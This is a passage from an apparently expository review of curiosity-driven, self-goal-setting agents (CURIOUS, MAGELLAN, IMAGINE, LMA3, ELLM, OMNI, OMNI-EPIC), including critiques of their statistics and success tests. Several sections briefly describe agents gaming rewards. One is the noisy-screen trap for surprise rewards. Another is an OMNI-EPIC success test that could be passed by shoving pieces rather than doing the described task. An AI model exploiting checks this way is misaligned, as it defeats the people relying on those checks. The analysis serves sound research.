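In five runs where the designers had not set the order of tasks, the robot always learned Reach first and Push second. It then learned Stack before Pick and Place, after it, or at the same time. A few lucky successes on either task raised the robot's measured progress on it, which led to more practice and then more successes, so chance early in a run affected what the robot specialised in next.

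Colas and colleagues then compared CURIOUS with an agent that had the same network but chose modules at random. They added up to seven distracting modules, in which the robot had to push cubes that moved randomly and were out of its reach. With seven distractors and four achievable modules, the random agent devotes only 36% of its practice to things it can learn. CURIOUS's advantage grew with the number of distractors. With seven, CURIOUS still devotes about a quarter of its ordinary practice to distractors through its random choices alone.

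Forgetting is common in neural networks because training on one skill can overwrite another. In one run, the robot's competence at Pick and Place, which it had already learned, dropped after about 80,000 episodes. Absolute learning progress rose, so the program assigned the module more practice. This run is only an illustration because Colas and colleagues could not make forgetting happen on demand.

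The researchers simulated a sensor fault as a controlled test. The robot first learned four modules, one of which was to push the second cube. After 237,500 episodes, they shifted the perceived position of that cube by 0.05 units, equal to the tolerance for success, and left the error in place. Average success fell by about a quarter because one of the four skills no longer worked. CURIOUS needed 43,000 episodes to recover 95% of its earlier performance, and the random agent needed 78,000. Each figure comes from ten runs. Using the absolute value of learning progress is essential to this result, because a program that rewarded only improvement would have responded to the sudden failure by practising something else.

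### Predicting competence over thousands of goals

CURIOUS has only four modules, so it can test each one hundreds of times. Counting successes separately for each goal becomes impractical when the goals are sentences. An agent with 25,000 goals and 500,000 episodes can attempt each goal only 20 times on average, which is too few to measure progress on most of them.

One remedy is to stop training at intervals and test the agent on every goal. This captures transfer, meaning how practice on one goal changes competence at others, but the tests take an enormous number of episodes. Gaven and colleagues place OMNI, which combines learning progress with a language model's judgement of what is interesting, among these methods. Other designers have an expert sort the goals into groups, then measure progress for each group. This takes far fewer episodes, but the groups may be wrong, and the method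 assumes that practice in one group has no effect on another.

Gaven and colleagues instead trained a language model to predict the agent's competence. Their agent is itself a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters. It reads a description of its surroundings and chooses actions, and it learns from success and failure by reinforcement learning. MAGELLAN adds a second version of the same model with its own trainable weights. This version reads the same goal and surroundings, and a small network attached to it outputs a number $C_\theta(g)$, the predicted probability that the agent will reach goal $g$. After an episode with outcome $r$, which is 1 or 0, the loss is

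$$-\,r\log C_\theta(g) - (1-r)\log\left(1-C_\theta(g)\right).$$

The loss is small if the model gave a high probability to the actual outcome. Training uses the latest 5,000 outcomes and favours the most recent.

The program also keeps the last 100 versions of the predictor's weights. To estimate learning progress on a goal, it asks both the newest and the oldest version for a prediction and takes the absolute difference:

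$$|C_{\theta_t}(g) - C_{\theta_{t-N}}(g)|,$$

where $\theta_t$ are the current weights and $\theta_{t-N}$ the oldest ones it has kept. Neither prediction requires an attempt. If the agent has just learned to grow carrots, the newer version may also predict more success at growing tomatoes, because the model represents the two sentences in a similar way. Tomatoes then show progress even if the agent has never tried to grow any.

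This generalisation depends on training the language model. When Gaven and colleagues froze it and trained only the small network on top, the agent got no further than growing plants. When the policy and the predictor shared trainable weights, the agent mastered everything except the hardest goals.

### The goals in Little-Zoo

The researchers tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text-only world. A goal combines an instruction with a scene, such as "Grow lion" in a scene with water, a carrot seed, a baby cow and a baby lion. The agent has to water the seed, take the grown carrot to the cow, and then take the grown cow to the lion. This requires ten actions in the right order, and the agent has at most 15. It gets a reward only if the lion grows.

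The full space contains almost 20 million goals, of which 92% are impossible, often for reasons that the agent can discover only through experience. For example, the agent cannot grow a desk, or grow a lion without water. Searching this space for learnable goals was too slow, so the researchers drew a smaller set of 25,000. Of these, 80% were impossible, 16% involved grasping an object, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1%, or a few dozen goals, growing a carnivore.

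Gaven and colleagues compared MAGELLAN with three other ways of choosing goals over 500,000 episodes, with eight runs of each method. The first drew goals uniformly. The second tallied successes for each goal, and the third tallied them for each of five groups defined by an expert. The researchers put all the impossible goals in their own group because the third method would have failed completely otherwise.

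MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups that reached a success rate of at least 90% in all four achievable categories. The agent with separate tallies tended to return to goals it had already encountered and never mastered the carnivore goals. The agent with expert groups learned faster than MAGELLAN, mainly because its random choices landed on impossible goals less often. Every method still made at least 20% of its choices at random, and these landed on an impossible goal one time in five with expert groups, compared with four times in five for MAGELLAN.

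The comparison shows that MAGELLAN estimates learning progress well, but it provides little evidence about whether learning progress is the best drive. Gaven and colleagues describe methods based on learning progress as particularly robust, and they cite experiments in which people who could choose their own activities also followed it. However, neither their tests nor those of CURIOUS included the rule of choosing goals of intermediate difficulty. When Florensa and colleagues compared that rule with learning progress in Goal GAN, the choice made little difference to how fast the ant learned. Little-Zoo is also deterministic, so a goal of intermediate difficulty there is one that the agent can still learn to reach reliably. MAGELLAN's predictor could just as easily supply the success rates for the intermediate-difficulty rule.

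### Goals the agent has not seen

A separate test measured how well each method predicted competence on goals absent from training. The average error was 0.11 for MAGELLAN and 0.09 for the expert groups, which had the advantage of being given each new goal's group. It was 0.53 for the separate tallies, which assign a competence of 0 to any goal without a record. MAGELLAN was least accurate on carnivores, with an error of 0.30, because it overestimated how well the agent's skill would carry over to new carnivores.

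The researchers also looked at how the predictor represented the goals internally. The representations had no visible order before training. Afterwards, similar goals lay close together, and many of the impossible ones had formed clusters according to what was missing from the scene, such as water or a plant. The predictor had learned part of how the world works using only a record of successes and failures.

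To test whether this helped when the goals changed, Gaven and colleagues stopped one training run every 50,000 episodes, replaced all the goals, and let each of the four methods continue from there for another 50,000 episodes. The result depended on how much the agent was learning at the time. At the first stop, it had mastered grasping and plants and was making no progress on anything else. MAGELLAN therefore had nothing to generalise from, and the method using expert groups found the next learnable goals sooner. After 150,000 episodes, the agent was still learning to grow carnivores. MAGELLAN recognised the new carnivore goals as similar to the old ones and continued with them, so it did as well as the method using expert groups and better than the other two.

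Later in training, when the agent had learned nearly everything, a change of goals lowered its success rate under uniform sampling and under separate tallies, and the rate did not recover within the 50,000 episodes. MAGELLAN and the expert groups maintained it. The new goals always came from the same categories as the old ones, so the agent was tested only on new combinations of familiar objects and instructions. Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising from such a small model and controlled world to open-ended learning in real settings.

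### Later uses, and who supplies the goals

*HERAKLES* (2025), a hierarchical language-model agent, uses a modified MAGELLAN to select its goals. The agent can complete several goals in one episode, so each time it needs a new one, MAGELLAN estimates progress on every goal from the agent's current state and selects again. The modified version also stores each outcome several times, paired with different states from the same episode, which gives the predictor more varied examples.

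Pappalardo suggests measuring learning progress, like difficulty, only after the agent has adapted to a goal. An agent might fail every first attempt while becoming much better at learning from those failures, and the usual measure would show no progress. He leaves testing this to future work.

In both CURIOUS and MAGELLAN, people supplied the goal space and the agent only chose goals within it. For CURIOUS, Colas and colleagues defined the modules by hand and wrote their success tests. They describe the agent's instructions as "do whatever you want, but be curious", but the robot could pursue only goals that its modules expressed. They regarded the hand-written modules as temporary and expected later agents to construct their own. For MAGELLAN, Gaven and colleagues generated the 25,000 combinations of instruction and scene before training began. *HERAKLES* also chooses from a fixed set of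 goals.

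## Goals invented in language by IMAGINE and LMA3

Language can let an agent set goals that are neither on a fixed list nor modelled on states it has already visited. For example, someone who understands "grow" and "tree" can form the goal of growing a tree without having watched one grow.

In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) built IMAGINE, an agent that uses language to invent its own goals. They borrowed the idea from the study of children. Piaget had noticed that young children narrate aloud what they are doing, and Vygotsky later argued that they also use this speech to come up with new plans and goals.

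### Playground and the social partner

The IMAGINE agent acts in Playground, a flat square world with three objects in each scene. The agent is a disc that can move and can grip and release objects. There are 32 types of object: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, water and food. Each object is red, blue or green. An animal grows if the agent brings it food or water, a plant grows only if the agent brings it water, and furniture never grows. The agent's input includes each object's type, position, colour and size but not its category, so the input doesn't show that a cat and a dog are both animals.

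A small grammar defines the possible goals. Each uses one of three verbs, as in "go bottom left", "grasp red cat" and "grow green animal". Of the 256 achievable goals, the researchers set aside 64 for testing. Three quarters of the test goals are to grow a plant or a "living thing".

The agent starts with no goals and no knowledge of language. It acquires goals and language from a social partner, a script that stands in for a parent. At the end of each episode, the partner lists what the agent has achieved, such as "you grasp red door". The agent drops the word "you" and stores the rest as a goal. The partner never describes test goals that the agent achieves, but by default it describes every other achievement and makes no mistakes.

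The partner also sets up the scene when the agent picks a goal. It places the objects the goal requires and fills the remaining places with random ones. If the goal is to grow something, it adds a suitable supply as well.

The descriptions also train the success test. The agent labels the final state of an episode as a success for every sentence the partner produced and as a failure for every other goal it knows. From these examples, a neural network learns to output yes or no for any combination of state and sentence, and this output is the reward for training the policy. The researchers therefore never wrote a reward function for an individual goal, though they did write the script that determines which descriptions are true.

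### Forming goals by swapping words

IMAGINE forms new goals by comparing sentences it already knows. If two sentences differ in only one word, it treats the two differing words as interchangeable and swaps them in its other sentences. Suppose it knows these three goals:

- grasp red lion
- grow red lion
- grasp green tree

The first two sentences differ only in the verb, so "grasp" and "grow" become interchangeable. Replacing "grasp" with "grow" in the third sentence gives "grow green tree", which the partner has never said and never will.

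The rule operates only on words, so the same swap turns "grasp red lamp" into "grow red lamp", which is impossible, and other swaps produce nonsense such as "go bottom top". Once the agent has discovered all the training goals, the rule can generate 136 new sentences. Of these, 56 are test goals, or 87.5% of the test set. The other eight test goals contain the word "flower", which the partner never uses, so the rule cannot form them. Colas and colleagues report that 45% of the imagined goals are achievable, although 56 of 136 is 41%. Most of the impossible goals involve growing furniture or supplies.

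When imagination is switched on, the agent draws its goals with equal probability from the known set and the imagined set, without measuring difficulty or learning progress. The drive in IMAGINE therefore consists only of the swapping rule and this even split, applied to whatever the partner considers worth describing.

### What imagination changed

Colas and colleagues ran each version of the agent ten times. The main version succeeded on the training goals 95% of the time. The table below gives the average success rate on the test goals, with and without imagination, for two policy designs.

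| Policy | With imagination | Without imagination |
|---|---|---|
| Object-based | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Flat | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The object-based policy applies the same small network to each object separately and then adds up the results, so whatever it learns about one object carries over to the others. The flat policy takes the whole scene as one long list of numbers, and it succeeded only about 40% of the time even on the training goals. Imagination helped only the policy that could already generalise. This makes sense because a new sentence is of little use as a goal if the agent doesn't know how to act on it.

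Plants provide the clearest example. The partner describes the growth of animals but never that of plants. Before the agent began to imagine goals, it responded to "grow" goals for plants by bringing food and water equally often, as it would for an animal. Food does nothing for a plant, so this could work only about half the time. The success test generalised better, because it had learned from animals that "grow" depends on a change in size, and it marked the goal as achieved only when the agent had brought water. Once the agent set itself the goal of growing plants, this signal trained the policy to bring water more often. The agent corrected its behaviour without any feedback from the partner on growing plants, although the partner did help by putting water in the scene whenever the agent chose that goal.

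Agents that imagined goals also took food and water to furniture more often than agents that did not. Colas and colleagues compare this to a child trying to feed a doll. A simpler explanation is that the rule for imagining goals forms "grow red lamp" in the same way as "grow green tree", and the agent has no prior knowledge that lamps don't grow.

The researchers then changed the mix of imagined goals to find out what mattered:

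- With only half as many imagined goals, the agent still improved. It did about as well on the plant goals it had not imagined as on those it had.
- With random strings of words added to the usual goals, the improvement in test success was no longer significant.
- With nothing but random strings, there was no improvement in test success either.
- With a perfect list that contained every test goal and nothing else, the agent did about as well as with the swapping rule, but it did not feed the furniture more than an agent without imagination.

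All of these versions increased how often the agent carried out the interactions named in the test goals, whether or not it was aiming for them. Almost any unfamiliar goal seems to make the agent try more things, but to get better at reaching new goals, it needs a reasonable share of its imagined goals to make sense. As future work, Colas and colleagues suggest training several success tests and discarding any imagined goal for which the tests give different results.

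### How much the partner needs to describe

Describing every episode in full would exhaust a human partner, so Colas and colleagues tested agents with less feedback, using five runs per condition. They compared these agents with a baseline that had no imagination but received full descriptions after every episode. An agent with imagination matched the baseline on the test goals even when the partner was present in only a random 10% of episodes. When the same amount of feedback came in the first 10% of training instead, it did significantly better than the baseline. The early descriptions taught it what the words meant, and it could then practise on its own.

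Imagination again brought the agent up to the level of the benchmark when the partner gave only one positive and one negative description per episode, or did so in only half the episodes.

A partner can also describe too many outcomes. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) studied agents in ScienceWorld, a text-based game with simulated physics. They confined the agent to a kitchen and chose 14 goals of increasing difficulty that lead up to freezing and boiling water. When the partner described only these 14 outcomes, the agent scored an average of 72 out of 100. When the partner described everything the agent brought about, the agent collected around 50,000 goals, many of them about containers inside other containers, and scored zero, though the researchers stopped these runs halfway. Useful examples were so rare that the network almost never trained on them.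 An agent that received the 14 goals directly but no descriptions of what it had achieved scored 4.

The choice of what to describe therefore largely replaces the formula for difficulty or learning progress used in other systems. The two can also be combined. The best agent in ScienceWorld preferred goals that it reached about half the time, sometimes pursued several in a row, and explored at random afterwards. It scored 87, and its results varied much less from run to run.

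Teodorescu and colleagues also gave an agent 100 impossible goals alongside the usual 14. Each impossible goal was "a substance called" followed by an invented name. The agent scored 68, not significantly different from the ordinary agent's 72. This fits the finding from Playground that even nonsense can broaden exploration. However, the ordinary agents in ScienceWorld could only pursue goals they had already achieved at least once, so they had no equivalent of IMAGINE's swapping rule.

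The partner influences which goals the agent forms, so people can also use the partner to steer the agent. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) discusses IMAGINE as an early step towards agents that ordinary people could teach.

### A language model takes over from the script

The partner in Playground works because researchers wrote a grammar for everything that can happen there. A richer world would need a much longer grammar. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT instead. They describe the language model as a crude stand-in for human interests and common sense, and call their agent LMA3, for language model augmented autotelic agent.

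LMA3 acts in CookingWorld, a text-based kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. It has 25 steps per episode and chooses each action from the 30 to 50 available. It starts with no list of goals. The same language model, with three different prompts, handles everything related to goals.

The first prompt makes the model a relabeler. After each episode, the model reads a log of what the agent did and lists up to ten goals the agent achieved, whether or not it was trying to achieve them, along with the step at which it achieved each one. If the agent took a knife from a drawer and sliced a potato, the relabeler might write "find a knife and use it to cut a potato".

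The second prompt makes the model a goal generator. It receives the log of the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached. It writes a new, more ambitious goal and breaks it down into two to four goals from the list. One example in the prompt is "do the dishes", which consists of picking up the plate, putting it in the sink and washing it.

In its third role, as judge, the model rereads the log and decides whether the agent reached the main goal, the subgoals and each goal that the relabeler listed. The relabeler's goals need checking because it sometimes lists goals that the agent did not reach. The judge's prompt includes examples of goals to reject, such as cooking an omelette in a game that has no omelettes.

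LMA3's agent learns in a much simpler way than IMAGINE's. For each goal, it stores the shortest series of actions that has achieved it and replays that series when the goal comes up again. To pursue a longer goal, it replays several series in a row, sometimes cutting the last one short, and then tries random actions, favouring those it has seldom used. This works only because every episode starts in the same kitchen. Colas and colleagues chose this method to save money, since a run of 10,000 episodes already cost about $240 in calls to the language model. They were interested in how the agent generates goals and don't claim that its skills would carry over to another kitchen.

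LMA3's intrinsic drive is in the wording of its prompts. The relabeler has to list the "most interesting, impressive, novel or creative goals" in the log, and the generator has to find a goal that is "new, interesting, or creative". LMA3 has no numerical measure of these qualities. OMNI also uses a language model to judge what is interesting, but does so to filter tasks. LMA3 doesn't track its own success rate or learning progress, and Colas and colleagues regard this as one of the main things to add.

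### Nine thousand goals in one kitchen

In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. Many were plain, such as "slice a yellow potato". Others used words that do not appear in the game, as in "refrigerate the yellow apple", "waste food" and "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer".

A count of sentences says little about variety, because "grab the knife" and "pick up the knife" count as two goals. Colas and colleagues therefore also used a measure from ecology, which treats the first word of each goal as its species:

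$$D^q = \left(\sum_{s} p_s^q\right)^{\frac{1}{1-q}}.$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of goals that begin with verb $s$. With $q = 0$, the formula counts the verbs. As $q$ approaches 1, it gives the number of equally common verbs that would produce the same variety. If an agent uses four verbs equally often, both values are 4. If one verb accounts for 97% of the goals and the other three for 1% each, the value at $q = 0$ is still 4, but the value as $q$ approaches 1 falls to about 1.2. The formula is an imperfect measure of variety because it treats "grab" and "pick" as different verbs despite their similar meanings.

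Removing parts of the system showed that the goal generator, which starts after 4,000 episodes, added only a little variety. Its longer goals were also rather alike, since nearly all involved some sort of meal, such as a vegetarian or colourful one. Colas and colleagues attribute this to the limited kitchen environment.

The examples in the relabeler's prompt mattered more. In one version, the prompt contained 11 simple examples, such as "roast a white onion". The full version used 11 more elaborate ones, including "use the oven for the second time" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it". The elaborate examples produced a lasting increase in the variety of goals, and more of the goals combined several actions. Variety fell sharply when the examples didn't spell out some reasoning before each answer.

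LMA3 came up with thousands of goals that nobody had written, but 11 lines of text from the researchers clearly affected what kinds of goals it invented. Reading its prompts would therefore help a good deal in predicting what it would pursue.

Colas and colleagues also checked whether LMA3 had learned things that a person might want done in a kitchen. They wrote 69 goals, which LMA3 never received. One was to prepare the recipe in the cookbook, and the rest were about going to the kitchen or picking up, cutting, cooking, eating or opening particular things. At the end of training, they used an accurate, hand-written test to search LMA3's stored behaviour for ways to achieve these goals, and found that it could achieve 98% of them. A version without the goal generator and the elaborate examples also reached 98%, so neither was necessary for the basic skills. An agent trained directly on the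 69 goals reached 100%.

### When the judge is wrong

Colas and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 episodes. The judge missed 9% of the real successes and counted 9% of the failures as successes. It was a version of ChatGPT from early 2023, and a current model would probably do better.

The effect of the judge's 9% error rate depends on how hard the goal is. Suppose the agent reaches a goal in 10 out of 100 attempts. The judge will correctly label about nine of these as successes, but it will also label about eight of the 90 failures as successes. Nearly half of the successes the agent counts would then be false. If the agent reached the goal in 90 out of 100 attempts, only about 1% would be false.

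The program keeps the shortest series of actions that the judge has accepted, so a false success can also replace a real one that takes more actions. And because the relabeler and the judge are the same model, they may share misunderstandings. Colas and colleagues give "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish" as an example of a goal. Judging by the list of 69 goals, the kitchen has only two kinds of potato, red and yellow, so this goal is impossible there unless the model meant something other than colour.

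IMAGINE's success test also made errors, but it learned from examples that the script had labelled correctly. LMA3 has no such source of correction, because its judge provides the only success labels during training and is not updated by what happens in the kitchen.

### ELLM and rewards for following suggestions

A few months before LMA3, Du, Watkins and colleagues used a language model in a more limited way in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023). Their method, ELLM, rewards an agent for doing what the model suggests. They tested it mainly in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive.

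At each step, a program describes what the agent can see and what it is carrying, and the language model suggests some things to do. If there is a tree and a cow nearby, it might suggest "chop tree" and "attack cow". After the agent acts, another program writes a caption $c$ for what it did. The reward depends on how similar the caption is to the closest of the suggestions $g_1, \dots, g_k$:

$$r = \begin{cases} \max_i \Delta(c, g_i) & \text{if this exceeds a threshold } T, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

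A second language model turns each sentence into a vector, and $\Delta$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The agent gets the reward for a given suggestion only once per episode. When Du and colleagues removed this limit, the agent repeated a few easy actions and explored little else.

Crafter normally has 17 actions, one of which does whatever suits the object in front of the agent. The researchers replaced this action with separate verb-noun combinations, which gave 260 actions, many of them absurd, such as "drink furnace". An agent rewarded for novelty alone has no reason to avoid these. Over five runs, ELLM learned to unlock about six of the game's achievements per episode. Agents rewarded for various forms of novelty unlocked fewer than three, while an agent that received only sensible suggestions and exact rewards unlocked nine.

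About 65% of the model's suggestions were sensible and possible in the agent's situation. The most damaging errors were omissions, because an omission can block everything that depends on the missing skill, while a false suggestion wastes some of the agent's time. For example, the model never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine stone, so the agent had no incentive to learn to make one.

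Captions also caused errors. When Du and colleagues replaced the accurate captions with ones from a trained network, the agent often received rewards for things it had not done, especially when two descriptions shared a word. For example, chopping a tree also tended to earn the reward for chopping grass. The agent performed somewhat worse but still learned well.

ELLM differs from LMA3 in how much the goal has to do with the agent's behaviour. In one version of ELLM, the policy receives the suggestions as an input. In the other it does not, and this version explored about equally well during the first stage of training. It could probably guess from the situation what would earn a reward. This second version has a reward that comes from goals, but by the definition in Colas and colleagues' survey the agent itself has none. (The first version proved more useful later, when the researchers gave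 the agents particular tasks.)

ELLM and LMA3 also differ in which goals they can reward. ELLM compares a suggestion with the caption of a single action, so it can reward only what that caption can express. LMA3's judge reads the whole episode and can assess goals that depend on order or repetition, such as bringing an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher.

### Later language-model agents

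Goals made from other goals tend to become longer. *HERAKLES* describes how learning stalls if each new goal takes longer to master than the last. LMA3 would eventually have this problem, because it builds long goals by joining recorded actions and has only 25 steps. *HERAKLES* trains two policies together, a language model that selects skills and a lower-level policy that carries them out.

*Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback* (2025) argues against asking a language model for tasks before the agent has explored. A model that doesn't know the environment will propose irrelevant tasks, as ELLM's model did when it suggested building houses in Crafter. The alternative is to let the agent explore first and then derive skills from what it did. LMA3's relabeler already worked in this order, and its goal generator at least received a log of the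 previous episode.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) lets the user keep influencing an agent that otherwise sets its own goals. The agent reads the user's input and then generates its own goal before it starts any task.

### Three ways for a goal to be new

All of these systems produce goals that no researcher listed, but the goals are new in different ways. A goal can be a new combination of words, describe an outcome the agent has never brought about, or set a new standard of success by dividing outcomes into successes and failures in a way no earlier goal did. The table below applies these distinctions to goals from the three systems.

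| Goal | New combination of words? | New outcome? | New standard of success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Grow green tree" (IMAGINE) | Yes | Usually | No, "grow" means what it meant for animals |
| "Grow red lamp" (IMAGINE) | Yes | No, it is impossible | No |
| "Refrigerate the yellow apple" (LMA3) | Yes | No, the agent had just done it | No, it means putting the apple in the fridge |
| "Waste food" (LMA3) | Yes | No, the agent had just done it | Yes |
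| "Chop tree" (ELLM) | No, both words are in the list of actions | Yes, the first time | No |

IMAGINE's goals are most novel in the outcomes they target. The agent can set out to grow a tree before anyone has told it that trees grow, and practising makes that outcome more likely. It may have watered a tree by accident earlier, but its partner would not have mentioned it. The impossible goals are new only as sentences, although pursuing them led to new behaviour, such as carrying water to lamps. None of the goals has a new standard of success, because swapping words among three verbs and a fixed list of nouns cannot produce a goal that succeeds for a new kind of reason.

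Most of LMA3's 9,000 goals come from the relabeler, which describes things the agent has already done, so these outcomes cannot be new to the agent when they become goals. The goal generator can propose new outcomes. For example, it proposed a meal of fried potato and roasted apple served on a dining chair, which the agent might never have prepared even if it had mastered each step.

LMA3's advantage is that it can invent new standards of success. "Waste food" groups actions that are unrelated under the game's rules, and the agent can't tell from those rules which actions count. The example of the refrigerated apple shows that not every unfamiliar word creates a new standard, so the number of new standards must be well below 9,000, though nobody has counted them.

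These standards are new to the agent but familiar to people. The language model learned what counts as wasting food from human writing, and Colas and colleagues intended it to pass on such ideas. IMAGINE's standards also came from people, through the script, but a goal in LMA3 can include part of its own standard. The goal of tidying up "by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer" specifies what counts as tidy, and another goal could specify something else. The judge still has to interpret the words, and its interpretation stays fixed throughout the agent's life.

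## OMNI and its model of human interest

A robot that can kick a ball into a goal can usually still get better at kicking it in from a metre further left, then from two metres, and so on. Each variant shows learning progress for a while, so an agent that selects goals by learning progress could practise such variants forever. The problem is extreme when goals are written in language, because changing a number or a colour in a sentence makes a technically new goal. Research on open-ended learning tries to build systems that never run out of new things to learn. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) describe the inability to measure which learnable tasks are also interesting as an Achilles heel of this research.

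Earlier researchers tried to define interest with a formula, but their programs tended to find ways to score well without doing anything interesting. A reward for surprise, for instance, can keep an agent in front of a screen of random noise. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a language model to judge what is interesting instead of trying to define it. People write a great deal about what interests and bores them, and a model trained on that writing should have learned some of their taste.

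### The sampling rule

OMNI keeps learning progress and adds the judge to it. The program tells the language model which tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others are interesting. Let $w_i$ be the weight that task $i$ gets from its learning progress, and let $m_i$ be 1 if the model calls the task interesting and 0.001 if it calls it boring. The agent then practises task $i$ with probability

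$$p_i = \frac{m_i w_i}{\sum_j m_j w_j}.$$

Suppose an agent in Crafter, the Minecraft-like game in which Du and colleagues tested ELLM, can already collect wood and has three tasks left.

| Task | Weight from learning progress | Verdict | Share of practice, learning progress alone | Share of practice, OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a stone pickaxe | 0.2 | Interesting | 40% | 99.85% |
| Collect seven pieces of wood | 0.3 | Boring | 60% | 0.15% |
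| Collect a diamond | 0 | Interesting | 0% | 0% |

Under learning progress alone, the agent spends most of its practice on the wood. Adding the judge's verdict almost eliminates that practice. The diamond gets no practice under either rule. Because the verdict only multiplies the learning-progress weight, it can't make the agent practise something interesting that it isn't yet able to learn.

OMNI greatly reduces the weight of boring tasks, but not to zero, so their number still matters. With a thousand variants of the wood task, each with a weight of 0.3, learning progress alone would give the pickaxe about one attempt in 1,500, while OMNI would give it 40% of attempts. With a million variants, OMNI would also give it only about one attempt in 1,500. A filter like this works on a long list of tasks, but an endless list also requires a way to propose good ones.

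Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI in Crafter, BabyAI (a grid world with instructions such as "go to the red ball") and AI2-THOR (a simulation of household rooms). Their agents did better with OMNI than with uniform sampling or learning progress alone. The researchers also compared the language model's judgments with an oracle, a set of ideal judgments they wrote by hand. Because the oracle reflects their own opinion of what is interesting, agreement with it is evidence that the model's judgments match theirs in these worlds, but little evidence that they match those of people in general.

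### Tasks written as code

In OMNI, the world and its possible conditions were fixed before training. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) loosened this restriction by having language models write the environments as well. The system generates a task description, then Python code for the task's world, reward and success test. The robot is a simulated R2D2 with six actions: do nothing, move forward, move backward, turn left, turn right and jump.

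The system keeps an archive of tasks, which starts with three descriptions the researchers wrote. It picks an archived task at random, retrieves the ones most similar to it, and shows them to a language model along with whether the robot learned them. The model then has to suggest a new task that is both learnable and interesting. Faldor and colleagues chose similar tasks over very different ones because they wanted each task to serve as a stepping stone to the next.

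Another call to a language model turns the description into code. If the code doesn't run, the program sends the error message back to the model, up to five times. It then retrieves the archived tasks closest to the new one and asks a model whether the new task is interesting compared with them, which may mean novel, surprising, diverse or worthwhile. This second check is needed because the generator saw only a small part of the archive. Faldor and colleagues compare it to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to check whether it is new.

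If the task passes, the robot trains on it by reinforcement learning, starting from the policy for the most similar task it has mastered. If the robot fails to learn the task, the model that wrote the code revises it, for example by simplifying the world or changing the reward. After a set number of attempts, the program records the task as a failure, and failures also inform later proposals. In one run, the robot could not push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing. When it failed an obstacle course, the system produced one with fewer obstacles. Successes led to harder combinations. After the robot had crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system gave it a bridge with both, which it also learned to cross.

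OMNI multiplies measured learning progress by a language model's judgement of how interesting a task is. OMNI-EPIC leaves both to the language model, which uses the record of successes and failures to guess what the robot could learn next. Faldor and colleagues mention measuring learning progress only as a possible addition. The robot also has a separate policy for each task, so no policy takes the goal as an input. If the system counts as autotelic, the goals belong to the models, archive and robot together, as they did for Agent57 once its selection mechanism was counted as part of the agent.

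### What the success tests accept

The language model writes the success test as a function, along with the environment. Faldor and colleagues keep this test separate from the reward, which often includes hints that help the robot learn. For "run forward", the reward might depend on the robot's speed and how regularly its joints move, while the success test only checks whether the robot has gone far enough. The researchers expect the test to be harder to game because it doesn't affect what the robot learns.

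One published example shows how much a test can differ from its task description. The task requires the robot to clean up a construction site by picking up 15 bricks, metal scraps and planks, carrying them one at a time to the right bins, avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator, and returning to where it started. But the code counts a piece as picked up once the robot has touched it, and as placed once it has then touched the right bin. The bins are solid blocks, and nothing limits the robot to one piece at a time. The robot could therefore pass by pushing each piece against the right bin and returning to its starting point. It cannot carry the pieces as described, because none of its six actions lets it lift anything.

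The success test also reads its list of placed pieces from the function that calculates the reward. A robot that learned to exploit the reward by shoving would satisfy the test with the same movements, so the separation offers no protection here. (No robot ever tried this task, which comes from a long run in which the researchers skipped the training and assumed that every task succeeded.)

For the runs with training, Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to judge whether the robot had completed its tasks. Their judgements matched the automatic test 72.7% of the time. This agreement is modest. If people judged 70% of the attempts successful, a test that always returned "yes" would match them 70% of the time. Errors also have lasting effects, because the archive influences everything that follows. The system builds on a skill that the robot doesn't have if the test wrongly records a success,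 and a wrongly recorded failure makes it avoid a skill that the robot does have.

Faldor and colleagues tried showing snapshots of the robot to a model that can process images, which would have allowed goals such as arranging boxes to look like an elephant. However, the models available in 2024 were not accurate enough.

### How much the judge contributed

The long run lasted 200 rounds. None of the three starting tasks contained moving objects, but the system soon introduced moving platforms, buttons, levers and moving obstacles. Its tasks ranged from kicking balls at targets to sorting objects and searching a two-storey building for a missing person.

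To find out what the judge added, the researchers ran one version without the request for interesting tasks or the second check, and another without the archive. They measured variety by converting each task's description and code into a point on a two-dimensional map and counting the grid squares that contained at least one task. Faldor and colleagues report that the full system filled significantly more squares than either of the others, but they ran each version only three times. Even if every run of the full system had filled more squares than every run of a reduced one, an exact two-sided version of the test they used would give a p-value of 0.1.

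The other measure counts the tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the robot eventually solved, and that a language model labelled interesting given those already solved. Over five runs of each version, the full system again scored significantly higher, and its count was still rising when the runs ended. However, this measure favours the full system, because a language model both helped to select its tasks and graded them afterwards. The map of tasks is fairer evidence because it doesn't depend on judging which tasks are interesting.

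In the one run with training that the paper describes in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the second check rejected only one task. Either the generator's tasks were already interesting, or the check was lenient.

Two years later, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* objected that systems which generate environments as code often discover isolated behaviours without progressing steadily. The paper's own system also uses models to write environments, but these are meant to build the agent's competence step by step.

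### A drive that nobody can write down

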